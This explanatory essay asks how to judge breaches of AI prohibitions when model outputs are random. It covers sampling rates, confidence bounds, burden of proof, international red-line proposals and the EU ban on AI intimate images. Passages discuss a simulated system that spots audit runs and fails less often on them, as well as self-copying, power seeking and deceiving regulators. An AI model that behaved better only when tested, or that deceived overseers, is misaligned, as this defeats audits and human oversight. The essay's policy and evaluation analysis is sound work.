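# Single occurrences and behaviour rates in judging breaches by AI systems

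## Random outputs, behaviour rates and what counts as a breach

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, produce their output partly by chance. A model given the same request twice may refuse it the first time and carry it out the second. This is harmless for most uses, but it becomes a legal problem when a statute, treaty or licence prohibits some output or action outright. A large service handles millions of requests a day, so something that happens once in a million requests happens daily. An authority making a breach finding (a decision that someone has violated the prohibition) can treat each such act as a breach, require that the act occur more often than some limit, or base the finding on what the provider did to prevent the act. Regulators of food, medical devices and nuclear tests faced the same choice before AI, and much of their arithmetic also applies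 to AI.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the end of the network turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to these probabilities (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The first word drawn can therefore determine whether the model refuses or answers. If an apologetic opening has a probability of 99.9% and "Sure" has 0.1%, about one run in a thousand opens with "Sure", and the rest of the text continues from that opening.

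Operators use a setting called temperature to control how random the draw is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more likely. With only the two openings above, the odds against "Sure" are 999 to 1 at temperature 1, about 32 to 1 at temperature 2 (the square root), and about a million to 1 at temperature 0.5 (the square). Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes "Sure" about 30,000 times more likely without changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it).

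Random sampling also affects whether real models refuse, though less tidily. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven open models refuse when the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). At temperature 2, the models still gave a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that initialises the random generator). For 18 to 28% of the prompts, the label changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. Some of that variation is labelling noise, because another language model assigned the labels, and two such judges agreed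 on only 89.1% of the responses they both read. Both experiments used open models, so they provide little evidence about the largest commercial ones.

A lawyer may care more about which requests were unstable. In one of the models Larsen tested, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the fifteen self-harm requests were. These categories are rough because they were produced by keyword matching. Instability was worst where it is least clear what counts as harm, which is also where a prohibition is hardest to word.

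Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation entirely. According to the programmer Simon Willison's 2025 summary of an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, the main reason is that a server's load varies, which changes how many requests it processes together and therefore the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that fixes this, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It gives each request its own seed and can repeat the same output even above temperature zero. An investigator with the seed and the settings could then replay a disputed run. This would help to prove what the system did, but it would not change the rate of the behaviour, because the seed only determines which of the possible outputs occurred.

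### Run, instance, model, deployment

A *run* is one execution of a model on one task or prompt, from the input to the final output or action. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Beckmann and Butlin use *model* to mean the abstract function determined by an architecture and a set of weights, and many instances share the same weights. Hardware is not a reliable way to tell runs, instances or models apart, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve several conversations at once. Users get by without these distinctions, as *This Is So Claude!* (2026), an essay on how people recognise an AI character, points out, but anyone who wants to attribute an act needs them.

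The prohibited act happens in a run, but shutting down the instance that produced it achieves very little, because every other instance has the same weights and the same probabilities. The tendency to produce the act belongs only partly to the model, since it also changes with the system prompt and the temperature. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, argues that legal obligations should attach to a *deployment*, meaning the model plus everything the operator sets up around it, namely the prompts, the tools and memory it can use, the caps on its resources, the conditions under which it may act, and the fallback when it may not. Any fine would have to fall on the company that chose those settings, because it is the only party involved that can pay.

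### Three rules for the same ten events

Suppose a law prohibits AI models from giving users working instructions for making chlorine gas, an example also used in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A provider's assistant handles ten million runs a day, and one run in a million produces the instructions.

Under an *act rule*, any single prohibited act is a breach. The provider commits about ten breaches a day, and one authentic transcript is enough to prove one of them without any statistical argument. The rule also reflects how the harm happens, since a single act can hurt the person who breathes the gas. But the number of breaches then depends on the size of the service as much as on the provider's care. A small firm that runs the same model a thousand times a day will see an event about every thousand days. Even if its model were ten times worse,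 it would see one only about every hundred days and would look more careful than the large provider. One can reply that the large provider really does release ten sets of instructions each day, and that an authority can adjust the penalty instead of the finding.

Under a *rate rule*, a breach requires the behaviour to occur more often than a stated limit. The ten daily events are lawful under a limit of two per million, but under a limit of one per two million the provider is in breach, even on a day with no event. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, defend limits of this kind. They want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure probability before anyone tests, as aviation does with one in a billion per hour of operation for functions such as flight control. They compare this to speed limits, which already accept a certain number of accidents. The comparison is fair,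 but it is also the best argument against rate limits, because a legislature that sets a limit of one in a million accepts about 3,650 sets of chlorine instructions a year from this one provider. It might tolerate that for chlorine. But where a single failure would be a catastrophe, a possibility that Jones and colleagues raise for high-stakes risks, a tolerated rate makes sense only if it is so low that nobody expects the event ever to happen.

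Under a *safeguards rule*, the breach is the failure to take adequate measures to prevent or correct the behaviour. The ten events become evidence, along with whatever the provider did on the day after the first one. A provider with good filters and quick repairs may not be in breach even if events occur, and one with no filter may be in breach before any do. The rule's weak point is the word "adequate". To judge adequacy, a court will want to know how often the provider knew the behaviour to occur, so rates tend to matter again. deVadoss proposes a hybrid in which the developer files a claim about its failure rate with an expiry date and an alarm threshold. The developer then commits a violation by running the system past the expiry date, or past an alarm without withdrawing it. Airworthiness certificates similarly lapse when the owner stops the required maintenance.

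### Counting rare events

If each run shows the behaviour with probability *p*, then *n* runs produce *np* events on average. At a probability of one in a million, ten million runs a day produce ten events on average. The daily count varies, but on about 39 days in 40 it lies between 4 and 17, so a day with 15 events is no sign that anything has changed.

The chance of at least one event in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because each run avoids the behaviour with probability 1 − *p* and a clean record requires all *n* runs to avoid it. For the provider in the example, the chance of a clean day is about 1 in 22,000, or one day in sixty years. A pre-release test of a thousand runs has only a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models process billions a day.

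People often confuse the expected number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) write that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will on average produce at least one harmful output each day. They approximate the probability by *np* = 1, where *n* is the number of queries and *p* is the chance of harm per query. The expected number is one, but the probability of at least one is 63%. This approximation is accurate only when *np* is far below 1.

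These formulas assume that runs are independent and have the same *p*. Users ask different things, so each query has its own probability of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of at least one occurrence as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Sending one bad prompt a thousand times is a different experiment from sending a thousand varied prompts once each.

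An authority observes *k* events in *n* runs and has to infer which values of the rate *p* fit that record. The standard tool is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence, the lower bound is the rate at which the chance of *k* or more events is 2.5%, and the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer is 2.5%.

If an act occurs once in *n* = 1,000,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate *p* runs from about 0.03 to about 5.6 per million, a more than two-hundredfold range. The lower bound solves 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, and the upper bound solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.025. The transcript is therefore enough to establish that the act happened, but one occurrence leaves its rate highly uncertain.

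An event that comes early is an exception. If it occurs within the first 25,000 runs, the lower bound is already above one per million, so a single event shows that the rate exceeds that limit. This holds only for a set of runs chosen in advance, because anyone who searches a billion runs afterwards can find a short stretch containing an event.

With no events, the lower bound is zero. If the full 5% error is assigned to the upper bound, that bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the upper bound is close to 3/*n*. Drug-safety researchers call this the *rule of three*, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, gives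 the example that no liver events among 1,250 patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one per million requires about three million runs without an event. The provider in the example completes that many runs in seven hours.

Stricter limits quickly become impractical to test directly. Showing that the breach rate is below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a breach for 95% confidence, or 4.6 billion for 99%. Levy and Perl suggest computing the sample size for this case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is very loose for rare events. Their method would require around two billion billion samples, so nobody could use it to issue the certificate.

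The value of a clean record also depends on how reliably the detector catches breaches. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thorough the detection was when a report lists zero events. If the filter that reads the assistant's transcripts catches half of the chlorine recipes, three million runs without an alarm support an upper limit of two recipes per million runs.

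### A rate over which runs?

The rate *p* is an average over some mix of prompts, tools and settings, called the *reference distribution*. It is therefore not a constant of the system, and it has no definite value until someone states the mix.

Suppose that one run in 10,000 contains a request for the chlorine recipe, that the model complies with one in a hundred of those requests, and that it never gives the recipe otherwise. The rate is one per million over all traffic but 1% over requests for the recipe, which is ten thousand times as high. Both figures are correct, but the provider will quote the first and the prosecutor the second. deVadoss writes the average as a weighted sum, multiplying each context's share by the failure rate in that context and adding the results. If a popular forum thread makes the request ten times as common, the sum rises tenfold with no change in the deployment.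 Drafters of a rate rule have to decide whether the provider has then broken the limit. They also have to define the contexts narrowly enough, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording alone can shift the probability of failure on a query by orders of magnitude.

A limit's strictness also depends on the unit. A run may be a one-line reply or an agent's full day of work with hundreds of actions, so "one in a million runs" is a far stricter limit for the agent. Aviation avoids this problem by counting failures per flight hour.

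An operator that chooses the mix of contexts used to test its service can influence the verdict. In a simulation of 500 services, each with eight contexts and a failure limit of 5%, deVadoss let the operator declare the mix from which an auditor would sample. Among services whose true failure rate was over the limit, the chance of a certificate rose from 0.2% when operators declared the mix honestly to 45.7% when they could tilt it toward their easy contexts. A sufficiently heavy penalty for the gap between declared and actual traffic brought wrongful certificates back to about the level under honest declarations, but the penalty only works if the authority can see the actual traffic.

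Averages can also hide a high failure rate among a small group of users. If 1% of traffic fails 15% of the time and the rest fails 2% of the time, the overall failure rate is 2.13%, and the system passes an audit of 400 runs 85% of the time. A guarantee for that small group would require an audit of about 31,200 runs.

A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. If its true failure rate is 6%, but it spots every audit run and fails 60% less often on those runs, it passes the audit 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% if it can't recognise them. The same paper's remedy is to select the audited runs secretly from real traffic and judge them afterwards. All of these figures come from simulations with invented failure rates, so their size means little, but their direction follows from the weighted sum and would be the same for a real service.

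### Who has to prove it

Engineers have long recognised two kinds of error in checking measured goods against a limit. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's guide to conformity assessment (JCGM (2012)) uses "consumer's risk" for the risk of accepting an item that fails the requirement, and "producer's risk" for the risk of rejecting one that meets it. The corresponding errors for AI are a *missed breach*, where a non-compliant system is cleared, and a *false finding*, where a compliant system is judged to be in breach. No test on a finite sample can rule out both, but a legal system can use the burden of proof to choose which one to keep rare.

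An accuser who carries the burden of proof must show that the lower bound on the rate is above the limit, while a developer who carries it must show that the upper bound is below the limit. The earlier record of one event in a million runs gave an interval from 0.03 to 5.6 per million, so if the limit is one per million, neither side can meet the burden. The developer is therefore cleared if the accuser carries the burden and found in breach if the developer does.

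The table gives the counts that decide a case at a limit of one per million, using the two ends of the 95% interval.

| Runs examined | Developer can prove compliance | Neither side can prove its case | Accuser can prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | never | 0 to 3 events | 4 or more |
| 10 million | 0 to 3 events | 4 to 17 events | 18 or more |
| 100 million | 0 to 80 events | 81 to 120 events | 121 or more |

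If a result falls in the middle column, the party with the burden of proof loses. The zone's relative width shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. JCGM calls the distance between the legal limit and the limit a tester applies a guard band. At ten million runs, the legal limit corresponds to ten events, but a developer with the burden of proof can have at most three.

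Placing the burden of proof on one side caps the rate of one kind of error, while the rate of the other depends on the sample size. If the accuser must prove a breach, a compliant system is wrongly found in breach at most 2.5% of the time, but with a record of ten million runs, a system at twice the limit avoids a finding in 30% of cases. If the developer must prove compliance, a system over the limit passes at most 2.5% of the time, but with the same record, a system at half the limit fails in 73% of cases. A developer who knows this will aim for a much lower rate, since a system at a tenth of the limit passes 98% of the time.

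An act rule amounts to a limit of zero on the behaviour's rate. An accuser can easily prove a breach, because one event puts the lower bound on that rate above zero. But a developer who had to prove compliance never could, because the upper bound stays above zero however many runs are clean.

Levy and Perl, like deVadoss, put the burden of proof on the developer. In deVadoss's standard case, with 400 audited runs and a limit of 5%, twenty failures would be exactly at the limit. The developer passes only with eleven or fewer, while an accuser who bore the burden would need at least thirty to show a breach. The main argument for their choice is that the developer holds the logs and can generate runs at will, whereas an outsider who pays for 10,000 runs of a system that fails at ten times the one-per-million limit will see no failures nine times out of ten.

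The case against is strongest where the sanction is criminal, because a defendant could then go to prison for having too little data. The need for data is also hardest on small firms. At a thousand runs a day, a newcomer needs about eight years without a breach to reach three million runs. The authority could accept artificial test runs instead, but the two sides would then have to agree on a reference distribution for the tests.

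## How proposals for international AI red lines word their prohibitions

In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition that governments would apply to every developer, with no exceptions for useful products. Scientists and campaigners have published several lists of red lines since 2024. The lists mix act, rate and safeguards rules, although most read like act rules because they name things a system must never do. None specifies how often a forbidden behaviour may occur. Their drafters also want developers to prove compliance in advance, which is hard to do without referring to rates.

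### The wording

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains five red lines, and a single event would prove something different under each.

| Red line | Operative words | What one event would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | No system "should be able to" do this without human approval and assistance | A breach, because the system has shown that it can |
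| Power seeking | No system should "take actions to unduly increase" its power | A breach, if the increase was undue |
| Weapons | No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | A breach only if the help was substantial |
| Cyberattacks | No system "should be able to" carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | A breach, if the damage was serious enough |
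| Deception | No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | Very little, because one deception is not consistent |

Only the power-seeking line simply prohibits an act. The two lines that say "able to" without further qualification prohibit a capability, so a system can breach them before it has done anything. For a model that samples its outputs, "able" is ambiguous. A system that copies itself once in a thousand attempts can do it, but an evaluator who gives it ten attempts will see no copying 99% of the time. If "able" means any chance at all, the rate limit is zero and no number of clean tests can show compliance. Reading it as "reliably able" implies an unstated rate limit above zero. "Consistently" comes closer to stating a rate limit but gives no number.

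IDAIS makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A mathematical proof could in principle support a limit of zero, but an evaluation on a finite sample can only support an upper bound on a rate.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The signatories want "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but they name no specific prohibited act and leave the choice of rule to the negotiators. Their only indication of the rule is that providers should be "accountable to shared thresholds", and a threshold can be a rate, a capability or an amount of harm.

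A companion essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, is more specific. It defines red lines as "non-negotiable prohibitions" and includes behaviours that a system must never show, even when a user asks for them. Its compliance test is less strict, requiring developers to show "with high confidence" that their systems will comply, much as nuclear operators must prove extraordinarily low failure probabilities before they start a plant. This is a rule about rates, with the burden of proof on the developer. A developer could pass the test honestly and still see the system commit the forbidden act a year later. The essay leaves open whether this would be a breach.

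The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, whose contributors include the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, has a similar gap between what is prohibited and what would prove a breach. It lists three properties that red lines should have: clarity (the behaviour is well defined and measurable), obvious unacceptability (a violation is a severe harm that society plainly rejects) and universality (the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times). Universality fits a rule against any single act much better than a rule limiting how often the act occurs, since a system's rate changes with the mix of requests it receives and so would differ between countries.

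The contributors offer nine examples, without advocating any of them as law, and word them all as things a system must not do. The examples include breaking into computer systems, impersonating a human and defaming real people. Most could happen in a single run, but discrimination usually shows only when someone compares many decisions. Before deployment, a developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The contributors also want built-in safeguards in case that argument is wrong, automatic shutdown when monitoring detects a violation, and penalties afterwards. This amounts to a safeguards rule before deployment and something close to an act rule after it.

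In 2023, Russell proposed that regulators immediately remove an offending system from the market and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue (Fortune, 2023). He set no minimum number of events for the market ban, so one seems to be enough. In a statement on the US senator Chuck Schumer's website, he also put the onus on developers to make a rigorous demonstration to regulators.

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference in London. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report by the organiser, The Future Society, lists ideas that gained notable support but not full consensus. Some would apply to a single act, such as a strict ban on responses that help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons. Others depend on scale, such as a ban on releasing systems that shift beliefs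 enough to threaten the autonomy of a large proportion of users. Under one proposal, governments would set "acceptable risk levels" and license private certifiers to check them, with loss of the operating licence as a possible penalty. This would be a limit on rates if the governments expressed the risk levels as frequencies.

Under some of the Athens proposals, whether a company is in breach does not depend on chance. Participants wanted to deny advanced models direct access to critical infrastructure, large financial services and the hardware the models run on, so that a model could recommend an action but never execute it without a person. A company would break this rule by granting the access, and an inspector could check for that without running the model. One reason participants gave was that no guardrail can stop every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).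 But they also proposed that publicly deployed systems must not "be able to" generate child sexual abuse material. If they are right about guardrails, a model that could generate this material without its filter breaks the red line however good the filter is. The European Union has since enacted a red line on AI-made intimate images, and its wording also determines how much a filter counts towards compliance.

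### Where the agreement stands

The Global Call's deadline is less than three months away, and a binding agreement by then looks unlikely. The Athens participants preferred to use procurement rules, sector regulation and existing treaties because they expected governments to avoid binding international constraints. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the opening speakers in the safety session aimed to make national rules compatible. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, one facilitator calls harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary", and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, describes the dialogue as "not a top-down platform".

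There was some movement towards common standards. A co-chair reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Costa Rica proposed working on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports before the 2027 dialogue. Negotiators would need most of that to count violations in the same way, so even the groundwork may not be finished by the deadline. The last 2026 meeting on the Athens participants' list of opportunities is the G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December.

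### The missing numbers

Few existing figures could serve as a model for a rate limit. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They give the example of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model gives to someone making a biological weapon. They think the phrase identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. Some laws do contain numbers, but these measure harm. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI models, defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures specify how severe an event must be, but not how likely.

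*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a template. It recommends that thresholds include an explicit risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood, but its examples use x%, y% and z% instead of actual figures. In one example, autonomous AI research speeds up AI development by y% and makes loss of control z% more likely. Omitting the figures is reasonable given how little data exists, but setting them is the hardest part of writing a rate rule.

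Raman and colleagues' advice on uncertainty is easier to use. When testers measure how much a model helps an attacker, they can compare either the average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they should collect a larger sample. With a 95% interval, a system exactly at the limit would pass about half the time if testers used the average, but only about 2.5% of the time if they used the upper end. Raman and colleagues also want the working threshold set well short of the red line, several levels short for self-replication, so an authority could act on a warning sign before the forbidden act occurs.

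*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance. It warns that even a verified score "below Y" on a risk evaluation needs a separate analysis of whether the rule achieves its aim.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found them split on red lines for automated AI research. One complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the risk behind it. Five clearly preferred transparency measures to rigid thresholds. The sample is small and most of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the split is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But the complaint about concrete red lines applies well to rate limits, since even an exact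 figure means little without a reference distribution.

### The case for an act rule

The first argument for act rules is clarity. Gu (2025) reports in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* that Russell thinks general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to easily write down what "safe" means, but that people can write down some things they definitely don't want. These acts can be vague too, and the World Economic Forum contributors concede that what counts as effective advice on weapons depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. But a rate rule is less clear still, because it has to define the act before anyone can count it and also needs a limit and a reference distribution.

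Deterrence is less straightforward. Russell argued, in the remarks Fortune reported, that his penalties would put the "existential risk" on the company and so give it a huge incentive to design compliant systems. The earlier provider, with ten million runs a day and a behaviour rate of one in a million, would lose its product on the first day. A model a thousand times safer would still have a 97% chance of producing an event within a year. If every large provider faced the same prospect, regulators would probably hesitate to impose the penalty, and companies would notice, which would weaken the deterrent.

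*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* responds to this by conceding that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance and concluding that they should start again. On this view, the required level of safety depends on what humanity needs for its protection, not on what developers can currently achieve. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a government would take today's models off the market to enforce the line. A government might do so for biological weapons, but it is hard to imagine one doing so for defamation, which is on the World Economic Forum's list of examples.

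Supporters of act rules also point to harms where one event is too many, such as an irreversible loss of human control. This is a strong argument for prevention but a weaker one for an act rule, which produces a breach finding only after the event, when it may be too late to matter. The same essay makes this point about fines and liability, and therefore calls for proof before deployment. That proof would have to show either that the act is impossible or that its probability is extremely low. An act rule can still help if near misses count as breaches, for example when a system starts to copy itself and an operator stops it.

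An act rule also means negotiators don't have to agree on a tolerated number. A government would find it hard to sign a treaty that permits a certain quantity of child abuse images, and lobbyists would target any figure it accepted. The Athens participants expected any chosen limit on AI self-improvement to be politically and technically contentious. Without a number, the bargaining shifts to words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", and to the regulator's decision about which events to pursue. An openly stated number at least lets the public see what its government has accepted.

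### The case for a rate rule

The main argument for a rate rule is that no developer can promise zero breaches from a model that samples its outputs, and a prohibition that every developer breaches doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones. The best answer is that the law can regulate the whole deployment, not just the model. An agent with no network connection cannot break into an outside computer through the network, whatever text the model produces. Jackson and colleagues cite work that combines deterministic guarantees for categorically unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. This approach is attractive where engineers can physically or logically block the act, but it works less well for speech, because a model that can explain chemistry to a student already has much of what is needed to explain it to a poisoner.

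A second argument against act rules is that a large deployment can breach one through behaviour that a small deployment may never show. But under a limit on the rate per run, a provider can double its traffic, and with it the number of victims, without exceeding the limit. Legislators could instead limit the expected number of events per year across the whole deployment. At ten million runs a day, a limit of one event a year would require a rate below one in 3.65 billion. By the rule of three, proving that directly would take about eleven billion runs without an event, or three years of traffic.

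Hostile users make the problem worse because they can deliberately provoke a violation. At a fixed rate of one in a million, a competitor or activist who sends three million requests has a 95% chance of obtaining at least one. If rewording the prompt raises the rate to one in a thousand, three thousand requests give the same chance. Under an act rule with Russell's penalties, someone could take a rival's product off the market by paying for those requests.

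One argument for counting breaches provoked by hostile users is that these users are often the people the prohibition is meant to stop. Someone who wants a biological weapon will search for a jailbreak, and an average over ordinary traffic would hide the danger. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* therefore calls statistical error bounds insufficient and demands robust behaviour for essentially all human inputs. A rule based on rates can partly address this problem by measuring the rate over attacks and stating how much effort the attacker may use, but it would still miss an attack that the testers never thought of. For behaviour that a model must not start on its own, such as copying itself during routine work, a provoked event is weaker evidence, and an authority would want to know what the user did to provoke it.

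An act rule may also discourage developers from looking for breaches. If a company can lose its product over any detected event, its safest legal strategy is to test and monitor as little as possible. Raman and colleagues raise a related concern about capability tests: they don't want to penalise good-faith measurements that find small increases, and they warn against thresholds so low that anything detectable counts as intolerable. Supporters of an act rule can propose compulsory monitoring and incident reporting in response, which the Athens participants also recommended. But a regulator would then depend on logs from the company it may punish, so it would need independent access to them or a separate penalty for failing to look for breaches.

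## The European Union's ban on AI-made intimate images and the Grok case

The European Union chose a safeguards rule for the newest prohibition in its AI Act, the general AI law it adopted in 2024. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company is not automatically in breach if its image generator produces one such picture by chance. An authority must show either that the company built the system for this purpose, or that users can predictably get such pictures from it and the company has not done enough to prevent this. The rule sets no numerical limit, but several of its terms are hard to apply without knowing how often the system fails.

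### What the ban covers

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces their text. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to the *provider*, which puts the system on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

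A new paragraph, 1a, narrows both points. A provider is in breach if making this material is the system's intended purpose, as with "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. Otherwise, the provider is in breach only if two conditions are both met. The system's design must make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", even for users who don't substantially alter the system. The system must also lack adequate safeguards, meaning ones that reliably prevent this outcome and let the provider correct any misuse it notices or hears about.

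Most of the guidance on these words is in recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that added the ban. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles but cannot use them to override those articles. Under recital 12, the ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or realistic, partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. The recital allows brightening an existing nude photograph but not altering it to expose more of the body.

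The legislators also left providers free to develop the technical capability to make such material. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, states that "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition." The Athens participants, by contrast, proposed that public systems must not "be able to" generate child sexual abuse material. Under the EU text, a filter around a capable model can be enough for compliance.

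### When is an outcome reproducible?

For a general-purpose image generator, how much a single image counts as evidence depends mostly on the word "reproducible", which the amendments don't define. Engineers call a result reproducible if the same inputs produce it again. If the law used that definition, the word would exclude almost nothing, because an operator with the right serving software, random seed and settings can replay almost any output, including one that occurs once in a million runs.

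A more plausible reading is that an ordinary user who keeps trying will get prohibited material within a realistic number of attempts. The law sets no number of attempts, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. The table shows the chance of getting at least one prohibited image, assuming that attempts are independent and have the same success rate.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
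|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A failure that happens once in a hundred attempts will usually look like an accident to someone who tries ten times, but someone who writes a script to try a thousand times will almost certainly see it, probably about ten times.

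An investigator checking a reported prompt has the same difficulty. If 20 attempts produce no prohibited image, the prompt could still work up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a prohibited image. The investigator also needs the version of the system that the user had, because the provider may have fixed the fault since then, and failing to reproduce it now is weak evidence that the prompt didn't work earlier.

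The legislators partly settled the question of which reference distribution to use. Safeguards have to take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which recital 12 extends to foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards. A provider therefore can't rely on an average over harmless requests. However, results obtained only after significant technical modification, such as retraining the model on pornography, don't count against the original provider. This is a sensible way to deal with hostile users.

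### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. William Fry infer from the list that a provider who relies only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its measures are adequate. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material.

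Each requirement covers a weakness of the other. Suppose the best available filters let through one in a thousand deliberate attempts. A provider whose filter lets through one in twenty is behind the state of the art, even if that is much better than having no filter. If the provider matches the best filters, it has met the industry's standard, but an authority can still ask whether one in a thousand is good enough. The standard also changes as the best filters improve, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may be inadequate two years later even if it performs as well as before.

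The phrase "sufficiently reduce" is the closest the law comes to a rule about rates, but it sets neither a limit nor a starting point for measuring the reduction. Suppose two image services each receive 10,000 deliberate requests a day for prohibited pictures. The first would comply with half of them without a filter, and its filter cuts that a hundredfold, to 50 pictures a day. The second has no filter, but its model almost never complies and produces one prohibited picture a day. The first service has achieved the larger reduction, yet its remaining risk is fifty times higher. The article's wording favours judging services by the remaining risk, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and a system that produces 50 pictures a day is hard to call reliable.

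The recital also requires the reduction "in each specific case". "Case" could mean each AI system, which would fit the nearby requirement that measures be reasonable for the specific system. It could also mean each kind of request, and then a provider could not offset a prompt that usually works with thousands that usually fail. The second reading would protect people better, because abusers share the prompts that work.

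The word "demonstrably" affects what evidence a provider needs. An authority would normally have to prove an infringement before imposing a fine, but a provider with no test results will struggle to argue that its safeguards work. William Fry advises providers to document whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, keep evidence of their safeguards and tests, and have a process for handling reports. If 3,000 deliberate attempts produced no prohibited image, the rule of three would support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand, but only for the kinds of attempt tested.

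This sort of testing requires people to try to make illegal material. Under Recital 13, the ban on child sexual abuse material therefore does not block legitimate red-teaming (testing by deliberate attack) where national law provides a defence. For adult images, testers can use photographs of consenting volunteers.

### Accidents by users

The law prohibits deployers from using a system for the purpose of making the material, and recital 12 expressly excludes accidental generation. An advertising agency that asks for a beach scene and gets an unwanted nude of a real model has not breached the ban, even if the provider's safeguards were inadequate. The agency would breach it by deliberately making a single such picture. For deployers, the ban is therefore an act rule that requires intent, and the behaviour rate is irrelevant.

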